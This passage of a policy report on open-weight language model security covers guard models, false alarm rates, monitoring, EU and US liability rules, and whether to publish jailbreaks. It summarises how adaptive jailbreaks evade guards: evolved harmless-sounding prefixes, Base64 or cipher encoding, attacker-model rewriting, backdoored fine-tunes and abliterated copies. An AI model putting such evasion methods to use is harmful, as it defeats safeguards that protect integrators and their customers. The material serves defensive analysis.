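Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested an 8-billion-parameter guard and six other safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. Their main attack put harmless-sounding sentences in front of a harmful request, kept the combinations that came closest to working, and altered them over 30 generations. They used 100 harmful requests and ran the search three times. The attacker knew which safeguard was in place and could test prompts against it.

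With no safeguard, 74% of attacks succeeded. The guard cut this to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference, including a filter that looks for improbable text. That filter had blocked every prompt containing a known jailbreak suffix but missed every prompt written in fluent sentences, so an integrator that tested it only with the suffix would not have discovered the weakness.

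The guard did worse against a second attack, in which another model rewrote its own prompts. Despite the guard, 19% of these attacks succeeded, although the attacker had only a thirtieth of the search budget. Vicuna refuses much less than current models do, so the exact rates won't apply to a 2026 product. The difference between the two results is more informative, because it shows that success against one attack is weak evidence that a guard will stop another.

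Other tests of guards under attack point the same way:

- In *SelfGrader* (2026), the attacker adapted each prompt using feedback from both the model and the guard. With one such method, 93% of prompts got past Prompt Guard, a small guard from Meta.
- In *CourtGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4 was 87% accurate on two familiar kinds of jailbreak but only 50% accurate on a set of adaptive attacks.
- *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guards and finds that they have more trouble with requests written in a code such as Base64 or a Caesar cipher.

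*SelfGrader* and *CourtGuard* each introduce a competing guard that does better in the paper's own tests, so their comparisons may be biased toward the new guard, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed had no product of their own to promote.

#### False alarms

A guard that blocked every message would stop every attack, so detection rates mean little without the false alarm rate, which depends heavily on which messages the guard receives. The table draws on *GuardrailAgent* (2026), *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), *PGuard* (2026) and Alotaibi and Ahmed. Alotaibi and Ahmed's figure also includes the main model's own refusals.

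| Guard | Harmless messages in the test | Blocked or refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | General collection | 0.1% | *GuardrailAgent* |
| OpenAI Moderation | The same collection | 2.2% | *GuardrailAgent* |
| ShieldGemma-2B | Clinical questions | 1.3% | *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | Clinical questions | 6.4% | *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* |
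| Several versions of PGuard | Real text traffic | 3.69–5.05% | *PGuard* |
| 8-billion-parameter guard | Prompts written to resemble harmful ones | 26%, compared with 8% without the guard | Alotaibi and Ahmed |

None of these collections closely resembles the messages a furniture shop receives. The shop can get a better estimate by running a guard over last week's conversations and reading what it flags.

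Even a correct block can make the product worse. In the medical tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.2% on a measure of refusing harmful questions in a helpful way. With Llama-Guard-3-1B screening the questions, the score fell to 1.3% because the guard blocked them before the model could respond. A shop would want to write its own reply for blocked messages and include a way to reach a person.

Running a guard model needn't take much compute. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its 0.8-billion-parameter guard averaged 90.9 on seven benchmarks of harmful prompts, compared with 92.1 for the 4-billion-parameter version.

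#### Adding more filters

Integrators often stack several filters in the hope that one will catch what another misses. For two filters that see the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the share of attacks that get past both:

`p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))`

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of attacks that get past each filter alone, and ρ is the correlation between the filters' failures. If each filter misses 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated (ρ = 0), 1% get past both. If ρ is 0.5, 5.5% get past both, so the second filter still helps, but much less than its buyer might expect.

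In the experiment, extra safeguards did even less. All seven together let through 2.3% of attacks, too close to the 3% for the guard alone to count as an improvement. They also refused 83% of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with 26% for the guard alone, and 398 of 400 harmless prompts in a second collection. Part of the reason is that two of the safeguards changed the model's instructions or input, which caused refusals that no safeguard had caused by itself. The shop should therefore test the assembled system, because adding up separate test results would misstate both how many attacks get through and how many harmless prompts the system refuses.

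### Monitoring

An integrator that logs prompts, answers and tool calls can check whether anyone has already used a published jailbreak. Logs of outgoing connections are more useful against backdoors and intrusions. But ProjectDiscovery's researchers, whom Markovic quotes, warn that almost none of the tools companies run today would detect a backdoor like theirs.

Storing the logs costs little compared with paying people to read them. Suppose 10 of the shop's 10,000 daily messages are attacks, and its guard catches nearly all of them. If the guard has a 5% false-alarm rate, near the top of PGuard's range, staff will get about 500 false alarms a day along with about 10 real ones, and will probably stop reading them within a week. At a rate of 0.1%, they would get about 10 of each, which one person could manage. The shop could also raise an alarm only when the agent does something unusual,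 such as paying three refunds to one customer, and not when a message merely looks suspicious.

Monitoring fails when the harm is quick. A log may show on Monday that the customer database left the building on Saturday.

### Switching model or retraining it

An integrator whose model file has been tampered with has good reason to switch, preferably to the clean original. Switching may not protect against a jailbreak, since the new model may be vulnerable to the same string or to another one. The integrator should also check which model the replacement was built on, because moving from Qwen to one of the Nemotron models based on it could leave part of the problem in place.

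Splunk's *Beyond Open Weights* argues that companies should treat their choice of model as something they can keep changing. This is good advice for companies with the resources to follow it. The shop would have to keep its fine-tuning data, maintain a set of test conversations and try a second model on them before it needs to switch. If it starts only after the jailbreak appears, switching could take weeks.

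Fine-tuning is the most expensive fix for a small integrator, which needs the data, the hardware and someone who can tell whether the result is better. Without these, it could end up with a model like the retrained Qwen, which refused nearly all difficult but harmless requests. It would also have to repeat the work for the next jailbreak. For most integrators, retraining makes sense only if limits and filters don't prevent a serious harm.

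### The same agent with a small team and a large one

Suppose first that the shop has two engineers, who also maintain the website. They know where the model runs and can test the jailbreak on it. The fixes are mostly ordinary programming. By the evening they could turn off automatic refunds and tie order lookups to the customer's login. Over the next few days they could add a small guard, test it on old conversations and send blocked customers to a person.

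They probably can't systematically test the agent with attacks, read alerts at night or retrain the model. They also can't easily move to another model if a contractor did the fine-tuning and kept the data. They could pay a hosting company to run the model, but the host may treat a custom fine-tune as the customer's responsibility.

A large retailer that uses the same agent and has a security department and a machine-learning team can test every new model against hundreds of attacks, keep a replacement ready and have someone on call. But the extra staff don't necessarily make the simple steps faster. The retailer may have 30 products built on open models, and finding out which ones contain the vulnerable model could take longer than the small shop's entire first response. Its agents probably also have access to more systems, and changing their permissions may need approval from several departments.

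Integrators are best placed to limit what the agent can reach, because nobody else knows which tools it has or what a refund costs the business, so no developer could have set the €50 limit. They are much less able to judge or change the weights, especially when they are short of staff. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) notes that small companies and universities run models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, which have less capacity for learning to refuse. So the integrators with the fewest staff often run the models that most need outside protection.

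There is little evidence on how integrators behave, and what exists is not encouraging. Help Net Security gives no figure for how many enterprises keep poor records. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) includes a survey of 62 people, recruited partly through social media, of whom 53 had loaded or shared models. Participants reported how safe they felt running short scripts that differed only in a security setting, and the setting clearly influenced their answers. One of the settings was PyTorch's "weights_only", which an attacker could bypass until version 2.6.0. Neither source shows how often integrators test models for jailbreaks or install repaired weights.

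Not every integrator has the staff to test, monitor and retrain models, but a small staff is a weak reason for not setting sensible permissions. Two engineers who can build a refund tool can also put a limit on it. If they can't monitor how the agent handles customers' money, they can have people issue the refunds instead.

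## Who is obliged to act under licences, contracts and law

The furniture shop's engineers can cap refunds and the developer can retrain the model, but neither has to unless a licence, contract or law requires it. Open-weight licences impose almost no duties on the developer, and the laws apply mostly to whoever sells a finished product.

### What the licences promise

The Apache 2.0 licence covers Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b. It gives the integrator the files "as is", "without warranties or conditions of any kind", and excludes nearly all liability for damage, including damage caused by negligence. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses for v3.1, does the same. Neither licence obliges the developer to release updates, warn anyone of a flaw or answer a report.

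Meta's own licence for Llama 3.3 requires the integrator to "assume any risks associated with" using the model and to "indemnify and hold harmless Meta". So if an integrator's customer sues Meta over the integrator's product, the integrator has to cover Meta's losses. This reverses the usual arrangement in software contracts, where the supplier indemnifies the buyer.

The original licence of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version" of the model. The developer reserves the right to update it but doesn't promise to.

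Licences also affect who may repair a model. Apache and MIT let anyone publish a corrected version. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* warns that custom licences may restrict fine-tuning or the redistribution of derived weights, so an outsider should check the licence before sharing a repair. Apache requires people who change files to mark them as changed, which helps a little with tracing derived models if they comply.

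These disclaimers don't apply where the law forbids excluding liability, and they don't bind someone who is injured by a product but never accepted the licence.

### Downloading the model or renting it

An integrator that downloads a model usually has no contract with the developer apart from the licence. According to Cooley, the integrator is then responsible for access controls, monitoring, safeguards against harmful content, vulnerability management and compliance with breach-notification rules. The integrator may also have no indemnity if the model's output harms someone or infringes a copyright.

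An integrator that rents access from a hosting company has a second contract, which may include support, security commitments and some protection against claims. The host can reasonably promise to fix a bug like the one in vLLM within days, because it runs the serving software, but it is unlikely to promise that nobody will jailbreak a model it didn't train.

The shop could still ask for terms that require the host to pass on warnings it receives, offer the developer's repaired version within a set time, and keep the old version running while the shop tests the new one. A large customer is more likely to get these terms than a shop with two engineers. Any indemnity also needs careful reading, because one that covers only copyright claims won't pay for a leaked customer database.

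### Which EU rules apply in December 2026

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. The AI Act regulates AI models and systems, and the revised Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a defective product hurts someone. All three take effect in stages.

The main recent change is a provisional agreement of 7 May 2026 to postpone the AI Act's principal duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants (*The AI Resilience Gap*, 2026). The Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA* gives the new dates.

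| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting exploited vulnerabilities | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: checking components, repairing flaws, reporting upstream, support periods | Applies from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Applies since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
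| Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

This law covers software that users obtain and run themselves. In July 2026 the European Commission adopted guidance on it. The guidance isn't binding, but national authorities are likely to follow it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that it excludes web applications that people only open in a browser, unless they support the functions of another product. A coding agent that a programmer installs is therefore covered. The furniture shop's chat window probably isn't, and neither is a model that a company runs only for its own staff.

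The main duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that markets the product under its own name. According to the law firm CMS, any business that builds an AI model into its product and sells it under its own name is a manufacturer, whether it downloaded the model or reaches it through a provider's interface. So an integrator that sells installed software can't claim that the model's developer is the product's manufacturer instead.

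#### Reporting attacks

Since September, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the vulnerability, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. They must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain what they can do. Jones Day (2026) notes that the duty extends to products already on the market before December 2027. It also continues after support for a product ends.

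The reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, which the Commission interprets as when an initial assessment has made the manufacturer reasonably certain of it. ENISA's reporting platform opened without a field for the time of awareness, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), so manufacturers need to keep their own record of it.

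A vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Someone who jailbreaks a model on their own computer has the owner's permission, so the attack doesn't count, whatever they do with the answers. A fraudster's use of the same jailbreak on a shop's AI agent may well meet the definition. The guidance requires a manufacturer to report a flaw that comes from a component only if attackers have exploited it in that manufacturer's own product. An attack on one integrator therefore doesn't oblige the others to report, and they may never hear of it, which would leave them unable to prepare.

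#### Repairing the product and telling the developer

From December 2027, manufacturers must check third-party components, including free ones. Suggested checks include looking at a component's update history, searching vulnerability databases and running extra tests. For a model, manufacturers will have to rely mostly on testing, since the databases list so few model flaws. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that manufacturers must review whether new threats call for new tests, rather than just repeat the same ones.

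A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever maintains the component and remedy the problem in its own product. If it has written a fix, it must share that too. There are exceptions when the maintainer already knows, when there is no maintainer, or when the manufacturer no longer relies on the maintainer for new versions or fixes. The last exception could cover many integrators that have fine-tuned a model and stopped following its updates.

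Support must last at least five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less time. Hugging Face estimated that active interest in an open model lasts about six weeks. An integrator may therefore have to maintain a model for years after its developer has stopped working on it.

A duty to "remediate" a jailbreak is hard to apply when nobody can remove the weakness completely. The guidance accepts that some risk will remain, but Orrick reports that a manufacturer may have to change a product's design, functions or intended purpose if available measures don't reduce the risk enough. For an agent that pays refunds, this could mean sending more refunds to a person for approval. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover. Small companies don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

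#### Whether weights are software

The developer's position depends on whether model weights count as software, which the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't make clear. Under the Act's definition, something is software only if it "consists of computer code". In the March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), computer code generally means either machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which somebody writes in a programming language. BCLP, a law firm, describes software as any code that enables orders to be given to a computer.

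Weights don't fit these descriptions well, because the processor executes the serving software and uses the weights as numbers in its calculations. But those numbers determine what the product does, and a regulator that ignored them would miss much of what can go wrong with it. CMS assumes that the rules for components cover AI models and expects manufacturers to list them in a machine-learning bill of materials. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Cave and Botterman, 2025) found that the EU's digital laws are individually well targeted but significantly complex in combination. The Commission has deferred guidance on how this law fits with the AI Act.

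An integrator gains little if weights don't legally count as software, because its product still contains ordinary code and the law requires it to secure the whole product. It might, however, escape the duty to report a flaw in the weights to the developer, because the law defines components as software or hardware. That would be strange, since the developer most needs the report.

Whether weights are software matters much more for the developer. If they aren't, the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to someone who publishes only weights, although it might still apply to the loading code published with them. If they are, the next question is whether the model is free and open-source. To qualify, it needs a licence that lets everyone use, modify and redistribute it, and its source code must be openly shared. Llama's licence restricts some uses and requires very large companies to ask Meta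 for permission, so it probably fails the licence condition. The source-code condition is a problem for nearly every open-weight model, because nobody has settled what counts as a model's source code. If it includes the data recipe, none of the sixteen releases that Mozilla checked would qualify.

The law largely exempts free and open-source software that its publisher doesn't monetise. But it does apply to other products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. If a company gives away a model that doesn't meet the open-source definition, an authority could therefore argue that the company is a full manufacturer with a five-year support duty.

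#### Open-source stewards and hubs

A company or foundation may be a steward if it gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use but doesn't sell it. Stewards need a security policy that covers how developers handle vulnerabilities. They must also cooperate with authorities and, to the extent that they are involved in development, report exploited vulnerabilities. Unlike manufacturers, they have no duty to repair vulnerabilities, and the European Union exempts them from all fines.

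Under the July guidance, a company that offers both a paid and a free version of an open-source program is normally a steward for the free one. By analogy, a developer that publishes a model's weights and also sells access to the model on its own servers might be a steward for the published weights. The analogy is weaker if the free model mainly serves to sell something else, because under the guidance this can count as placing the free version on the market too. Hosting files on an open repository doesn't in itself make Hugging Face a distributor.

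### The AI Act

The AI Act regulates models directly, so its obligations don't depend on whether weights are software. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can perform a wide range of tasks, as quoted by Technology's Legal Edge. According to *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), publishing a model on Hugging Face is enough to bring its developer under the Act, even if the developer is based outside the EU, because people in the EU can then download it.

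Under the EU AI Act, a model's developer (the "provider") must normally keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. The second exemption is unfortunate for handling flaws, because companies that build on downloaded weights have more use for that information than customers of a hosted service do. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) limit the exemptions to models that have a sufficiently free licence, are not monetised, and have published weights, architecture and instructions for use.

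The exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must test it against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. The European Commission says the provider's risk management must also consider how people use the model in agents, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

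These rules are the closest EU law comes to a duty to repair released weights. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand mitigation measures when an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk, and it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could lead the provider of an open-weight model to release a repaired version and close the official repository, but it couldn't recover copies people have already downloaded. A jailbreak that lets customers steal refunds would almost certainly be too minor to trigger an order.

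#### When a modifier becomes a provider

An integrator that fine-tunes a model can become a provider itself. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give an indicative threshold of more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Even then, the integrator's duties as a provider cover only its changes.

Hardly any fine-tune comes close to the threshold, which would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations for a model trained with 10²⁵. ProjectDiscovery made its backdoor in two and a half hours on one GPU. At a generous estimate of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, that took 9 × 10¹⁸ calculations, less than 1/300,000 of the threshold. Computation is a poor measure of danger here, since a tiny fine-tune can remove all of a model's refusals without making anyone a provider of the model.

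Someone who modifies a model may still be the provider of an AI system built on it. If that system is high-risk, the EU AI Act requires protection against poisoned training data, poisoned models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. This requirement describes attacks on models more directly than any other part of these EU laws, but the EU has just postponed it.

### The Product Liability Directive

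The two Acts regulate what companies do, while the Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. She has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, though courts can ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases. The revised Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, so an "as is" clause won't protect it from her claim.

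The Directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of private data. It doesn't cover business losses, such as a shop's stolen refunds, and leaking a password doesn't in itself destroy data. Nobody could therefore bring a claim under the Directive for most of the attacks described so far.

A manufacturer can be liable when the defect is a missing security update, provided that supplying the update was within its control. It isn't liable merely because the owner failed to install an update it had supplied. A commercial developer of open weights could therefore have to give its users a repaired file without being responsible for the copies they never replace.

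Open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the whole product. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that commercial distributors of open-weight models, including cloud providers and companies that offer fine-tuning, would also be liable for foreseeable harm from missing safeguards.

That is plausible for a running service but less certain for a weights file. The Directive doesn't treat information, such as the content of media files or "the mere source code of software", as a product. The European Commission goes further in a footnote to its draft guidance, writing that computer code itself isn't a product for this purpose. A developer could argue that the numbers in a weights file are information too, and become a product only when somebody combines them with software that runs them.

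### State laws and lawsuits in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the normal reporting deadline at 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, also effective at the start of 2027, is similar but adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

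These laws deal with disasters. California's definition of an incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and injury caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights. Unauthorised access can hardly occur when the developer lets anyone download the weights. A jailbreak of a commercial chatbot wouldn't normally count as an incident.

None of the three laws appears to require a developer to repair a model it has released. SB 53 could have that effect indirectly, because a large developer must publish a safety framework and can face a penalty for not following it. If the framework promised repaired weights after certain incidents, the developer would have to provide them, so a cautious legal department has a reason to leave that promise out.

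American courts have said little about whether a model's developer is liable for somebody else's product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Google and the maker of a chatbot app after her son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed, including the claim that Google had supplied a component. The judge relied partly on allegations that Google had helped integrate its models into the app. The parties later agreed to settle, so the allegations never went to trial. A developer that only uploads weights does not help integrate them into a product, so a claimant would probably have to show that the weights themselves were defective.

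### One jailbreak, three organisations

Suppose a developer outside the EU publishes a model called Larch free under Apache 2.0 and earns nothing from it. A Dutch firm fine-tunes Larch into a customer-service assistant and sells it as software that shops install on their own servers. A Spanish shop buys it. In January 2027 a fraudster uses a published jailbreak to collect refunds and read other customers' addresses.

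The developer has the best chance of making a repair that all of Larch's users could adopt, but it may not learn of the attack and has almost no duty to make a repair. It promises nothing in its licence. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, it is at most a steward, if weights are software and Larch counts as open-source. Under the AI Act, it owes only a copyright policy and a summary of Larch's training content, unless Larch poses systemic risk.

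The Dutch firm is the manufacturer. Once it is reasonably certain of what happened, it has 24 hours to send the early warning, and it must tell the shops that use the assistant. In January 2027 it has no general duty under the Act to repair the product, although its contracts with the shops may require it to. If the attack came a year later and the Act's remaining duties covered the product, the firm would have to fix the flaw in its assistant. Assuming that weights count as a component, it would also have to tell Larch's developer, unless the developer already knew.

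The Spanish shop uses the product, so it has no duties as a manufacturer. But the addresses belong to its customers, and data protection law normally gives it 72 hours to notify the authority of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put those customers at risk. To recover the stolen refunds, the shop has to rely on its contract with the Dutch firm, and the contract may cap the amount.

If the Dutch firm instead ran the assistant on its own servers and shops used it through a browser, the Cyber Resilience Act would probably not apply, although the firm might have security duties under the EU's rules for cloud services. If a backdoor made the assistant give a customer dangerous assembly instructions and a wardrobe fell on her as a result, she could claim compensation from the Dutch firm without proving negligence, provided the product reached the market after 9 December 2026. The Apache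 licence would leave the firm little chance of recovering the money from the developer.

### Where the duty should lie

The first argument for putting the duty on developers is cost. If a thousand integrators use Larch, one good repair by its developer is far cheaper than a thousand separate attempts by firms without the training data. Developers also choose when to release a model and how much to test it first, and they have less reason to fix flaws if those flaws cost them nothing. FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found that a jailbreak published for the previous model still worked.

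Developers can reply that they don't know who uses their weights, can't install a repair and can't promise that a repair will stop the next attack. Someone who gives away a model has no income to cover claims arising from every use of it, and might respond to broad liability by not releasing weights at all. A developer outside the EU with no assets there might ignore the claim. These are good reasons not to hold developers liable for whatever happens in an integrator's product, but weaker reasons for developers to ignore reports or keep a known flaw quiet, since they can publish a notice without knowing who has copies.

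Integrators are easier to hold legally responsible than developers because they earn money from the product, have contracts with the people it may harm, and usually operate in the same legal system as those people. They also choose what the model can do. Larch's developer, for example, couldn't have known that the Dutch firm would let the model read addresses.

Small integrators can't judge or repair weights, and requiring each of them to retrain its model would waste a lot of money and produce some very bad models. But an integrator can meet much of its duty by limiting access, and if that doesn't make a product acceptably safe, it can leave out the dangerous function. Flaws that nobody has told the integrator about are a harder problem, because it can't respond to them. EU law will require manufacturers to report component flaws to the maintainer, but it doesn't require a maintainer that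 isn't itself a manufacturer to warn every other company using the component.

Integrators should answer for harm done through their products, as EU law already largely requires for installed products. Commercial developers of widely used models should have a narrower duty to accept reports, publish warnings that identify the affected files and, where a worthwhile repair is feasible, release it during a stated support period. This duty would cost a company such as Meta or Alibaba little compared with training a model. It shouldn't apply to a hobbyist who uploads a merged model for free, and integrators that choose such a model would have to accept that nobody upstream owes them a warning.

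## Whether publishing attack methods helps defenders more than attackers

A developer that warns integrators about a jailbreak also tells attackers that it exists. This risk is smaller for a hosted model, because the company can change its service before publishing the warning. With an open-weight model, many integrators will still be running the vulnerable weights when the warning appears, and some will run them for years. A duty to publish warnings is therefore justified only if the warnings protect more people than they put at risk.

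That depends partly on what the notice contains. A researcher who has jailbroken Larch, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, could publish four different things:

| What she publishes | What an attacker gains | What an integrator gains |
|---|---|---|
| The class of attack, such as gradual escalation over a long conversation | Little, unless he is new to the subject | An idea of what to test and which permissions to limit |
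| The name of the affected model | A target | A reason to check its own products |
| A working attack | Nearly all the work done for him | A test for its own copy, including a fine-tuned one |
| A fix | Possibly a clue to the flaw | Protection, once it has installed the fix |

### Catalogues of attack classes

MITRE ATLAS is a free public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, it began in 2020 as a joint project with Microsoft. The May 2026 release has 16 tactics (what an attacker wants to achieve at each stage), about 101 techniques (ways to achieve it) and 57 case studies. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. The other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, are specific to AI.

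In one case study, Microsoft's testers attacked an internal model that approved requests for computing resources. They queried the model until they could build a working copy, found requests that the copy judged wrongly, and got the real system to approve them. An attacker who targets a product built on an open-weight model can often skip the first step by downloading the model.

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a label for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The label is useful in deciding what to publish, because describing a feasible technique may give attackers an idea they haven't tried, while at least one attacker already knows a realized one.

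The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, or OWASP, publishes a shorter list for people who build applications on language models. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives the 2026 ranking:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
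10. Improper output handling

Each entry describes the risk, some attack scenarios and possible mitigations. "Excessive agency" means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. The furniture shop would make this mistake if it let its agent pay refunds of any size.

Security teams use both catalogues to work out how someone might attack a product, plan tests and find gaps in their monitoring. The catalogues also provide a common vocabulary. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that without one, teams often overlook risks or treat security as a checklist. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a similar resource, a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December.

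There is much less evidence about results. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over 20 new case studies and a move to monthly releases. OWASP (2026) reports more than 10,000 downloads of its new list within 48 hours. These figures show activity and interest, but neither organisation cites a study measuring whether its catalogue has made attacks rarer or more common, or improved defences.

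OWASP compared its experts' ranking of LLM risks with records of thousands of incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says fewer successful attacks reach public databases because companies work hard to stop them. If so, the warnings may be working. But the low count could also mean that victims don't notice or report the attacks, or that experts overrate the danger.

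Publishing classes of attack is probably still worthwhile. ATLAS draws on published research and known incidents, so a skilled attacker could have read much of the same material elsewhere, and a general description doesn't break any particular model. But MITRE is moving closer to publishing working attacks. Cunningham and Dotter describe software that imitates prompt injection against company chatbots so that defenders can practise. MITRE plans to release the code publicly, which will need more care than publishing a list of techniques.

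### What attackers know and what defenders can do

In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake text. Critics drew on arguments from computer security, saying that determined attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether those arguments apply to AI research.

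Shevlane and Dafoe's framework starts with what attackers would know without the publication. They may discover the method themselves or hear of it from other attackers. Researchers also often say that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept this as an excuse, because every researcher could use it to justify publishing. They want researchers to ask what rule they would like the whole field to follow.

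Attackers must also be able to use what they read. A theoretical paper may help only a few experts, while a finished tool helps people with no expertise. Publication makes the most difference to attackers who can apply the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone." For a jailbreak that works when pasted into a chat window, that zone includes almost anyone who can't write one.

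Defenders, too, may already know about the problem or be unable to act on the information. For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe also consider how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread. A solution is easier to spread when a website's owner can change its code centrally than when thousands of people must act separately.

Software vulnerabilities usually do well on these tests. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the bug, and automatic updates distribute it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a method published in 2003 for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The researcher, whom locksmiths called irresponsible, said there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up the master-key system. Each building's owner would have had to do that separately.

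The bug in Larch's loading code is like other software bugs, so the case for publishing it after a short embargo is strong. A tampered copy is also a good candidate for publication, because the person who planted the backdoor already knows about it and integrators can return to the original file. Naming the trigger is riskier, because it would let strangers use a backdoor that previously only one attacker could use. A jailbreak is closer to the master-key problem, since the remedy is incomplete and each integrator has to apply it. Unlike the buildings' owners, though, integrators can limit what an attacker can reach through the model without replacing it.

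Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities does. Their conclusion was mainly about people using AI to deceive others, for example by faking a chief executive's voice on the phone. Society can't easily stop relying on familiar voices, but an integrator can change its own product, so their questions are more useful here than their conclusion. Their framework also leaves out the non-security benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of AI companies.

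### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows how much protection it takes to make up for helping attackers. Suppose that publishing a jailbreak multiplies the number of attempted attacks by *k*, and that a share *m* of integrators becomes fully protected because of the publication. If attackers spread their attempts evenly over all integrators, then:

`successful attacks after publication ÷ successful attacks before = (1 − m)k`

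The total falls only if (1 − *m*)*k* < 1, or equivalently *m* > 1 − 1/*k*. If attacks triple, more than two thirds of integrators must protect themselves for the total to fall.

| Attacks multiply by | Share of integrators that must become protected |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | More than 33% |
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 3 | More than 67% |
| 10 | More than 90% |
| 100 | More than 99% |

If a company runs the model itself and patches the service before the researcher publishes, *m* is close to 1 from the first day, and even a hundredfold increase in attempts does little harm. With downloaded weights, *m* starts near zero and rises as integrators hear about the flaw and act, but it may level off well below two thirds.

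The delay does harm even if enough integrators eventually act. Suppose attempted attacks triple at once and stay at that level, while protection rises steadily to 90% over 30 days and stays there. Daily successful attacks fall below their old level after about 22 days, but the later reduction doesn't offset the earlier increase until about day 58. If protection reaches only 60%, successful attacks stay 20% above their old level indefinitely.

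The model also assumes that protection is complete, which is unrealistic for jailbreaks. If each protected integrator stops only a share *e* of attacks, the ratio becomes (1 − *me*)*k*. If publication triples attacks and a filter stops 60% of them, successful attacks rise by 20% even if every integrator installs the filter. For successful attacks to fall below their level before publication, the filter would have to stop more than two thirds of the tripled attacks.

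No integrator can stop an attacker who runs the model at home from using a published jailbreak. But publication makes little difference if he already has an "abliterated" copy, which has been modified to suppress refusals.

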